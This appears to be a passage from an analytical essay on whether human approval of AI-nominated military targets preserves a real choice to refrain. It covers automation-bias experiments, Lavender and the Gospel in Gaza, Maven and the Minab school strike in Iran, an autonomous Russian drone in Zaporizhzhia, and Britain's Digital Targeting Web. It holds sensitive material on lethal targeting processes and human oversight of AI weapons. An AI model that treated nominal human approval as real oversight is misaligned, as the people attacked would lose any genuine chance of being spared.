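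Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while software showed a red or green signal. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone worked with two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. The researchers calculated how much a perfectly rational user would contribute, measured how much the students actually contributed, and asked them how much they felt they had contributed.

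| Student's task | Software | Rational contribution | Measured contribution | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students with the hard task deferred to the better software much less than they should have. They overestimated their own ability, and would have made better decisions if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the signal. A second experiment with 30 students produced nearly the same result. It also showed that people rely less on software when its settings reflect priorities different from their own. When the designers set the system to miss almost no defects, which also produced many false alarms, the students' measured contribution rose from 43 to 85 per cent.

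The responsibility students felt was closely correlated with their measured responsibility (0.94 across the six group averages). But their feelings depended more on how good they thought the software was than on how much they had contributed. Every student had the final say on every item, yet those with the hard task and the better software rated their own part at only 2.5 out of 7. People may feel differently about killing than about a task with rectangles, but the result bears on the argument from agency because it suggests that a formal option to say no does not by itself make a decision feel like one's own.

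The measure has limits as a test of that option. An operator who studies every file but always agrees with the machine scores zero, the same as one who never looks. Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100 per cent. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it does not show the individual cases in which an operator changed the outcome. The operator whose responsibility was 9 per cent spared eight people whom the software had nominated.

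### Correcting a mistake and sparing an enemy

People may reject a machine's advice to attack because they think it has identified the wrong person, or because they accept that he is an enemy soldier but decide to let him live. The experiments on aircraft and rectangles deal only with the first reason. Their tasks have right answers, so a participant who departs from correct advice has made an error. An operator who spares the water carrier also departs from correct advice, and would therefore count as averse to algorithms by the standards of these experiments.

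Rejecting a machine's recommendation can also lead to an attack. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A high rate of refusal therefore protects potential targets only when the machine is recommending an attack.

The drone experiment comes closer to the second question, because participants decided whether to fire after they had identified the target. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decisions about firing at almost the same rate as their identifications, 62 and 67 per cent in the two experiments. Most of them seem to have treated the decision to fire as following from the identification. The design encouraged this, because the instructions said that failing to kill enemies would also lead to civilian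 deaths, so participants could not show mercy without putting civilians at risk. The robot also objected to mercy, with lines such as "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?"

One result suggests some reluctance to kill. Participants who first identified the people below as civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than those who first identified them as enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. But these participants were protecting people they had taken for civilians, as the law requires. The experiments therefore support the assumption that people often defer about who the target is, at least when they cannot check. They do not settle the claim that matters most to the choice argument, which is that this deference does not extend to the decision whether to attack.

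### An experiment on sparing

A direct test of that claim would start by removing doubt about the target. Researchers would tell participants, ideally serving officers, that lawyers had confirmed everyone on the screen as an enemy soldier they could lawfully attack, and that they could let anyone go without giving a reason. In half the scenes, the soldier would be doing something that has led people to hold their fire, such as bathing or burying a friend. In the other half, he would be equally dangerous and equally easy to hit, but doing nothing of that kind. After each decision, participants would say how sure they were that the attack was lawful, so that researchers could distinguish mercy from doubt about the attack's legality.

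One group would find the soldiers themselves in drone video. A second group would see the same video with a machine's nomination attached. A third would see the nomination with a score and a map position, and would have to click to open the video. For each group, the researchers would compare how often participants refused to attack when the soldier was bathing or mourning with how often they refused when he was not. If the first group's rates were 10 per cent and 2 per cent, those details would account for the difference of 8 percentage points. If the second group showed the same gap, the nomination would not have weakened their response to reasons for mercy. If the gap shrank to 1 or 2 points, participants would have deferred to the machine on the decision to attack as well as on the law. A small gap only in the third group would suggest that the screen's design was the cause. The researchers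 could then repeat the test with 15 seconds per decision, or with a supervisor who counts refusals.

Acts of mercy may be rare, so the experiment would need many decisions. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 8 to 2 per cent, the researchers would need roughly 200 independent decisions in each group, and more in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Sparing someone in a simulation also carries no real risk, which is a larger problem. The researchers could make some of the spared soldiers attack the participant's own side later in the game, but participants would still know that nobody had died. The refusal rates would therefore be a poor guide to what happens in war, though the differences between the groups could still show how a nomination affects people's willingness to spare someone.

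### Whether the public separates advice from action

*Beyond Killer Robots*, which appeared in May 2026, reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the uses, identifying possible targets for air strikes and suggesting attack options during combat, correspond to decision support in targeting. A third was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table gives the average ratings in six of the countries.

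| Country | Identifies targets | Suggests attacks | Destroys enemy units by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The autonomous system had the lowest rating of the six uses in all nine countries. In each country in the table, support fell more from suggesting attacks to carrying them out than from identifying targets to suggesting attacks. So people distinguish machines that advise from machines that act, but the difference is modest. The autonomous system's rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

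The same respondents gave much stricter answers when asked about principle. Average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was above 6 out of 7 in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The wording may explain part of the contrast. The question about the autonomous system described a defensive weapon and "enemy units", and some people may have pictured it shooting at missiles or tanks. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

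People who objected on principle to lethal autonomy were less likely to accept the autonomous system, but their objection was almost unrelated to their support for the six uses taken together. This pattern fits Shany and Shereshevsky's view that the moral objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to software that advises, but it is weak evidence that the public shares their reasons. Respondents' general opinion of AI's benefits predicted their answers much better than this objection did, even for the autonomous system, and more than a fifth of the Americans and Britons said they could not judge that system.

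The questions about decision support also didn't specify how much information the person in charge would see or how long they would have. Someone who approves of software that identifies targets may be imagining an officer with a full file and an hour to read it. The researchers propose experiments that describe the human oversight in more detail, which could show whether people still approve when the officer has only a score and 15 seconds.

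## Human approval of machine-nominated targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used decision support systems on a large scale in Gaza since October 2023, and the United States used them in its 2026 war against Iran. Both militaries say that people decide on every strike. To judge whether those people had an effective option to refrain, an investigator would need to know who could refuse a target, what information they saw, how long they had, what consequences they faced for refusing, and whether anyone did refuse. Only partial answers are public, and most come from anonymous officers and officials. Israel disputes much of their accounts, and the Pentagon has declined to discuss them while its investigation continues.

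### Lavender and the Gospel

Two Israeli systems became widely known during the war in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender with people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), in an account last updated in October 2026, says that the Gospel combines data from separate databases and suggests objects possibly linked to an armed group for an analyst to examine. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that AI had helped select many of them, and that the Gospel found enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

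Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Israeli partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, but a senior officer identified as B. said the number kept changing with the threshold. On days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings.

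About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on the list by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample contained 300 people, the true share of the list at the time was probably between about 87 and 93 per cent. But the result applied only to the threshold the staff had tested, and B. said that a broader definition of a Hamas member brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate also depends on whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without drawing a salary, should count as a member, a question another officer raised.

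Before a strike on a suspected junior member, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, and telling a man's voice from a woman's is quick. B. did dozens of these checks a day and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could reveal that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was how most of Lavender's mistakes happened. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

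The IDF calls the central claims about these systems false, and the two accounts conflict on several points.

| Point in dispute | Officers whom Abraham interviewed | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people and marks them as potential targets | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Checking a name | For junior members, a single check that the person is a man | An analyst examines the intelligence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the result |
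| Deciding to strike | Some intelligence officers authorised bombings themselves | An operational commander decides, and the officers who identify targets do not |
| Harm to civilians | Early in the war, a fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths for any junior member | A separate assessment for each strike |

The accounts may conflict partly because the IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. Staff under pressure can ignore a strict rule, but the officers also say that the army itself approved the shortcut, which the IDF denies. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible, and asks whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets properly after the machine first identified them. Both sides agree that the two systems exist and that analysts use them. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds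 and the 10 per cent error rate rest on the officers' testimony, and *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) warns that the reports are difficult to verify.

### Who could have spared a man in Gaza

The officer with 20 seconds was judging whether the man belonged to an armed group. According to the IDF, a commander then decided whether to kill him, considering policy and humanitarian matters as well as the law. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on this division. If a commander did consider each strike, the 20 seconds show only that the officer deferred to the machine about who the man was, which is compatible with their argument.

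According to the officers, the two decisions were not made separately. The army asked them to treat Lavender's finding essentially as an order, so a man who passed the check could be bombed once somebody had considered the likely harm to civilians. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when he came home, and the air force usually attacked at night, while his family was in the house. The discretion the officers describe was mostly to attack more people. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking programs without consulting anyone, and only later came to see this as a serious decision.

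The officers also describe attacks that did not happen, but for reasons unlike Orwell's. The army would not strike a junior fighter in a high-rise because that required an expensive precision bomb. When it lowered the limit on civilian deaths to five, B. found it hard to attack anyone whose whole family was at home. In their testimony about marking, checking and locating targets, none of the officers recalls sparing a man because of what he was doing, and they could rarely have learned that from a voice on a phone. One officer was surprised at having to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier, and nicknamed such people "garbage targets".

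It is less clear what would have happened to an officer who refused. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, which is pressure but far less serious than a court-martial. C., the officer who said that the targets never end, did not mind when an attack fell through. Rejecting one man may therefore have been easy, but an officer who rejected many would have reduced the supply of targets that superiors were demanding.

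The Israeli army set the policy that Lavender was used to carry out. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after building a file on each of them. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, regardless of rank. Staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people one by one, so the army turned to software. If the officers are right, the army's policy alone came close to turning the legal permission to attack into an instruction to attack, even though people still approved the strikes. The officers knew that there were families in the houses, which was the best reason for holding fire, but the army had decided in advance how many deaths among those families it would accept.

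In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky caution that anger, loose readings of the law and the conditions of urban fighting may also explain the deaths in Gaza. Abraham's interviews give some support to all three explanations. The officers had lost people on 7 October, one of them said that the army's lawyers had never before approved such high civilian losses so broadly, and all six agreed to some extent that Hamas operates among civilians. B. trusted the machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", B. said, and that "made it easier". This can be read as a defence of the software, since a cold procedure may kill fewer people out of revenge. But if the procedure also made it easier to kill people whom nobody had thought about, it weakened the reluctance that the option to refrain depends on.

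### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, for the American strikes. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). During planning, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, The Washington Post reported in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It also helped planners choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

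Many of the targets had been identified before Maven was built. The United States had prepared for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Maven could therefore recommend a building as a target for the first day of the war because an analyst had classified it as military many years earlier.

Several people could have stopped such a recommendation. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review targets, and a three-star officer usually gives the final approval, though a sensitive target can go higher. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, promised in March that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot". In past wars, staff took hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and check that they served the aims of the operation. Officials told the Los Angeles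 Times that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration to a federal court in Mississippi that AI had helped American forces "to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Common Dreams, which quotes the declaration, says that Stanley credited the Grok Gov Model, a version of Elon Musk's AI that runs inside Maven. Spill reports that he credited Maven's "workflows", which would include much besides a language model. Stanley was supporting the government's intervention on the side of Musk's company in a civil case, so he had a reason to stress the technology's usefulness. But his figure is consistent with other counts. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post,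 gives 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

Ninety-six hours is 345,600 seconds, so 2,000 targets in that time means one every 173 seconds. The White House's figure works out at one about every 250 seconds. Like the 86 seconds per strike that War on the Rocks calculated, these figures are only average intervals between one target and the next, and not the time anyone had to review it, because reviewers work in parallel. They can also do much of the work before the first missile flies. For any one stage of the process,

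average time per target = (number of reviewers working in parallel × hours each of them works) / number of targets

Suppose that Centcom had 20 desks for checking intelligence and staffed them around the clock for those 96 hours. (The staffing here is invented.)

1. The desks provide 20 × 96 = 1,920 hours of work, or about 58 minutes for each of the 2,000 targets.
2. If the same desks had started two weeks earlier, they would have provided 20 × 432 = 8,640 hours, or more than four hours per target.
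3. If one commander had to approve every target during the four days, and worked 16 hours a day, there would be 64 hours for 2,000 targets, or 115 seconds each.

Analysts can have plenty of time while the person who approves the strikes has almost none. An army can ease this shortage by dividing approvals among several commanders or by approving targets before the war begins. Approval before the war was possible in Iran, at least for fixed sites. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets beforehand.

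A commander who approves a strike on a building three weeks in advance may have an hour to think about it, but the decision cannot take account of anything that happens there afterwards. Unless somebody checks the building again before the strike, the commander is in much the same position as one who launches an autonomous weapon on a long patrol.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A school full of children is not a lawful target, so sparing it did not require mercy. The strike is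 instead relevant to the argument about human choice because it shows what the people who could have refused knew and what they did about it.

The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and the American target database still listed it as military. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been easy to identify online for years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years without correcting the entry.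 When the war began, targeting staff were using seven-year-old images.

Analysts tried to update the old target files before the attack but ran out of time. They started with mobile targets and the sites that posed the greatest threat, and left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan 2026), a summary of CNN reporting. That order makes sense for finding an enemy, since missile launchers move, but it protects civilians poorly because a building's use can change. The job was also too big to do quickly. The United States needed more than a year to update several thousand target files on North Korea, an effort it began in 2017.

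The databases flagged records that were out of date and needed another review. CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes anyway, and two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". American doctrine also allows a commander to order target vetting, a further check of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, but a former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, and the public does not know how the school was still approved as a target.

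Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Centcom relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain that expectation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. The feature has reportedly already caught some anomalies.

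The AI's share of the blame is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that ordinary human error was more likely. The newspaper noted that American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the CIA had used outdated maps and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. The false entry in Minab also came from people. Maven probably contributed by moving that entry quickly onto a list of strikes while staff thought the system was checking it.

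The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm never saw the target file. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Their reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack it. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

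The law required commanders to verify targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) also points to the duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

The commanders who approved the target had the rank to refuse it, and the alerts gave them a reason to wait for a newer satellite image, so there is no sign that software had taken the choice away from them. However, the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to complete the list. The commanders also had no picture of the soccer pitch and the painted walls. Such a picture would have shown that the attack was unlawful and made almost anyone hold fire.

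### Formal options, and refusals that nobody can count

Both armies left people a formal option not to attack. Even the Israeli officers who describe themselves as a rubber stamp say that people authorised the bombings. This meets Shany and Shereshevsky's standard, and neither war shows decision support removing the human choice as an autonomous weapon would.

Whether someone had an effective option to spare a person seems to have depended on rank. If the testimony is accurate, an intelligence officer who had 20 seconds to listen to a voice, and who understood the list as an order, had no such option. An American three-star commander had far more authority, but relied on files that other people had failed to correct and may have had little time for each. An Israeli commander who followed the IDF's procedure would have had the best chance to spare someone, because the procedure calls for assessing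 each strike separately and considering humanitarian reasons. In all these cases, superiors decided how many targets they wanted and how fast.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from learning much more about this. The Pentagon's investigators submitted their report on Minab in April 2026. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released the report in late September. The public does not know who approved the school as a target, or what that person saw on the screen. The IDF has published its rules, but its account includes no figures for how often analysts reject a suggestion or commanders decline a lawful strike.

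Refusals are also harder to discover than attacks, because reporters and investigators usually start from a destroyed building, and a rejected strike leaves none. The lack of recorded refusals is therefore weak evidence that nobody refused. Stanley's figure of 2,000 counts only the targets that American forces struck, so it doesn't show how many of Maven's nominations commanders rejected. Either military could settle much of the question by releasing its rejected nominations, with the reasons and the time each reviewer spent.

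## Systems between recommending and attacking

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and people approved the strikes, which is ordinary decision support. Other systems are harder to classify. A missile may steer itself towards a target a person chose, a gun may fire unless somebody stops it, and a drone may need a person's order only while its radio works. The choice argument depends less on the label than on whether a person can still spare a particular target and what happens if nobody acts.

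| System | When a person can spare the particular target | If nobody acts once the target is found |
|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a target a person chose | Until launch | No attack |
| Drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | Until launch, by sparing the whole station | Attack |
| Software that sends nominations straight to a drone | Only by disconnecting the two beforehand | Attack |
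| Supervised system | Until the time to stop it runs out | Attack |
| British Digital Targeting Web | Depends on how the army sets it up | Depends on how the army sets it up |

The last column matters because operators get distracted, fall behind or lose contact. When that happens, the water carrier survives under one arrangement and is killed under another.

### A missile sent at a chosen target

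A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch, but War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* treats it as carrying out a human decision rather than making one. American policy takes the same view. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

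This seems right for the officer who fires at the water carrier. She has seen him and picked him out, and he stays alive unless she acts. She may be unable to call the missile back, but little is likely to change before it lands, as with an artillery shell. The same seems true of most of the AI in the drones that Russia and Ukraine have used against each other. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), both armies had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen.

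Even a pilot who hands over control only for the final approach loses some choice. The Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* quotes Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, who points out that a human drone pilot can hesitate or decide differently at the last moment, even from far away. A pilot who has handed over control loses that chance in the final seconds, which may be when the camera is close enough to show a face.

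The case becomes less clear when the weapon can change targets. Before a strike, the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, learns what types of target look like, and it later compares them with the images from its camera. Sari writes in a post for the Lieber Institute that users set the policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. Suppose an officer chooses a particular rocket launcher, but it has gone by the time the bomb arrives. If the policy requires the bomb to abort, the officer's choice still governs the attack. If the policy lets the bomb strike another launcher nearby, nobody has chosen to attack that launcher or its crew.

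A failed radio link can also take the decision to attack away from a drone's operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents people from controlling them. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact will attack, fly home or crash in an empty field. If it is set to attack, soldiers who jam the link prevent its operator from choosing to spare them.

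### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was flying the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a system.

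According to Meduza's summary of the findings, which The New York Times first reported, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station. As it approached, it selected its final target by itself, probably the propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined Russian drones of this type found cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands.

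Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a drone without an antenna could have been following a route that people had fixed in advance, so the missing antenna does not show that the drone chose its target. The better evidence comes from the computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said that it held pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone would attack. These experts work for one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters examined came from two other drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the case the first of its kind if the findings hold up.

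If they do, people chose the station and the drone selected the tank. The operators could have spared the station by not launching, but nobody could stop the attack after launch. Unless the station was serving a military purpose, the law already required them to spare it, so doing so would not have been an act of mercy. The drone was apparently not searching for the three people who died. A pilot with a live picture might have seen people there and turned away, though a pilot willing to attack a petrol station might also have carried on.

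Whether the drone "selected" its target depends on how precisely one describes the target. If the target was the station, people selected it and the drone only worked out where to aim, but if the target was a particular storage tank, the drone selected it. The difference hardly matters morally for a tank, because nobody owes mercy to an object. It would matter if officers sent the same drone to a barracks and it picked out one man there. The officers would have chosen the barracks, but nobody would have had the chance to notice a reason to spare that man, such as that he was on his way to bury a friend.

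According to the Slovenian report, people in Zaporizhzhia have begun hanging plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that the drones' cameras will not recognise the shape. They can still affect the outcome, which counts against the idea that an autonomous weapon leaves its targets helpless. But they do it by confusing a program, and an appeal to the person who launched the drone would come too late.

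### Software that passes its targets to a drone

Connecting decision support software to a drone can produce an autonomous weapon, even if the software only recommends targets and the drone strikes only the people it is ordered to strike. If the software nominates a water carrier and its message goes straight to the drone, the drone kills him without any person having decided to attack him. Each manufacturer could still truthfully say that its own product was not an autonomous weapon.

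An army could keep an officer between the two machines. If she approves the water carrier and the drone goes directly to him, she is in much the same position as the officer with the guided missile. But suppose she approves forty men at breakfast and the drones search for them until nightfall. She has considered each man by name, which a commander who launches a weapon against a general category of target does not do. She still cannot consider what each man is doing when a drone finds him, and one may have been wounded or sent home by then.

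The technical barriers to such connections are falling. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British government's military research agency, has developed a common message format for sensors, drones and missiles from different manufacturers. The messages are small enough to get through when communications are poor. Dstl (2026) reports that in a live trial in Texas in March 2026, a single operator controlled sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target-designation tools and ground-launched missiles at the same time. The operator was in charge throughout, and a shared format does not determine who approves an attack. But it makes the officer's approval easier to remove, because the machines on either side of her can already exchange messages.

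### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain plans to connect machines in this way across its armed forces. The Digital Targeting Web, which the Ministry of Defence announced in May 2025, is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons on land, at sea and in the air. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), reports a pledge of more than £1 billion, with a basic version due in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The people in charge want to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030. Released slides, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in November 2026, describe the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

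The slogan could describe several arrangements. The web will also move data and match weapons to targets, and an army could automate all of that while an officer still approved every strike. If the slogan covers the strike itself, an "exception" could mean that officers watch the system and step in when they object, or that the software handles ordinary cases and refers difficult ones to a person.

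Referral would give an officer time to examine the few cases that reached her, which sounds safer, but somebody has to tell the software which cases are difficult. The obvious candidates are those where the law is in doubt, such as a target near a school or a poor match with the stored profile. The software would treat the water carrier as routine and not refer him, because he is plainly a soldier and is alone in a field.

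In the earlier example, the battalion's crews spared eight of every 100 lawful targets, or 80 out of 1,000. Suppose the software refers 5 per cent of cases to an officer, for reasons unrelated to the crews' reasons for mercy. On average, only four of those 80 people would reach someone who could spare them. Adding bathing and burials to the list of exceptions would help only with reasons for mercy that somebody had foreseen.

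The government's public position is more cautious than the slogan. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports defence minister Luke Pollard's parliamentary answer about autonomous weapons in general. Pollard promised "context-appropriate human involvement" and said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. An officer who approves each strike would satisfy this, but so might one who set the limits a week earlier, depending on how "context-appropriate" is interpreted. Semafor reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official told the Financial Times that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

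### A person who can only stop the attack

Armed forces have used supervised systems for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, assesses the threat, fires and checks the result. Its operator does nothing during that sequence, according to Sari, though the crew can switch the gun off. A briefing by POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries have automatic air defences of some kind.

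Armies accept these systems because people react too slowly. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. A missile also has nobody on board, so a gun that destroys one denies nobody the chance of mercy. That reasoning does not apply to an aircraft with a crew. It also does not apply to fixed guns that can automatically aim and fire at people who approach, which POST says Israel uses on its borders and South Korea has tested.

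Such systems create a difficulty for Shany and Shereshevsky, who count a person "on the loop", able to step in while the system is engaging a target, as exercising meaningful human control. They also hold that a formal option to refrain is enough to make decision support acceptable, however little time or information the person has. If the drone circling above the water carrier had a video link and a Stop button, a supervisor with ten seconds to press it would have a formal option to spare him, provided she was authorised to do so and the button worked. If such an option is enough for decision support, it seems to be enough for the drone too, and an army could answer their objection to autonomous weapons by fitting a button.

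They could accept this, since they do not call for a total ban, and say that they only ever objected to weapons that nobody can stop. That position is consistent, but it makes the objection very easy to meet. A supervisor who was also watching nine other screens would satisfy it, though having one would have changed little for the water carrier whom the drone killed.

They could also point out that a formal option requires the person to be technically able to say no. A supervisor has no option if the drone shows her the man for one second before it fires and she needs two seconds to see him and press the button, or if her signal takes too long to reach the drone. This requirement excludes buttons that cannot stop the attack in time, but it does not require any particular quality of judgement. A supervisor with ten seconds would meet it even if she could not learn anything about the man.

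A more promising reply starts from what happens when nobody acts. Suppose software finds 100 lawful targets in a shift, the operator has time to look at 50, and she would spare 8 per cent of the people she looks at.

| Arrangement | Attacked | Attacked without her looking | Spared by her choice | Left alone because she never looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only if she approves | 46 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
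| Attack unless she stops it | 96 | 50 | 4 | 0 |

If the operator reviews a share *q* of the targets and spares a share *m* of those, the first arrangement, which requires her approval, attacks *q*(1 − *m*) of all targets. The second, which attacks unless she objects, attacks 1 − *qm*. The difference is 1 − *q*, the share she never reviewed, and does not depend on *m*. It would disappear if she approved everyone in her backlog without looking.

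A defender of the Stop button could correctly reply that the operator made four merciful choices in both cases, and that the other 50 people survived the first arrangement only because she was slow. But the dignity complaint also concerns the people who die. With the Stop button, 50 people die without anyone having decided anything about them, whereas if attacks need approval, somebody has at least said yes to each death.

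The importance of the default fits Shany and Shereshevsky's argument from the structure of the law. When the default is to attack, the legal permission works as an instruction to attack unless someone countermands it. It also fits their argument from agency, since an operator who approves a strike makes it partly her own act. A supervisor can also make a killing her own if she watches the target for ten seconds and deliberately lets the strike proceed, so the default matters most for people whom nobody has time to consider.

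The reply requires that somebody actually decide about each target, not merely that somebody could have intervened. Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore have to stop treating a person on the loop as equivalent to a person in it. They could go further and ask for an effective option, with enough time and information to use it. That would exclude the ten-second button but still allow a supervised system whose operator has a clear picture and a minute to abort. It would also exclude decision support whose operator has only 15 seconds and a map reference, so Shany and Shereshevsky could no longer say that decision support escapes the choice argument simply because a person approves each attack.

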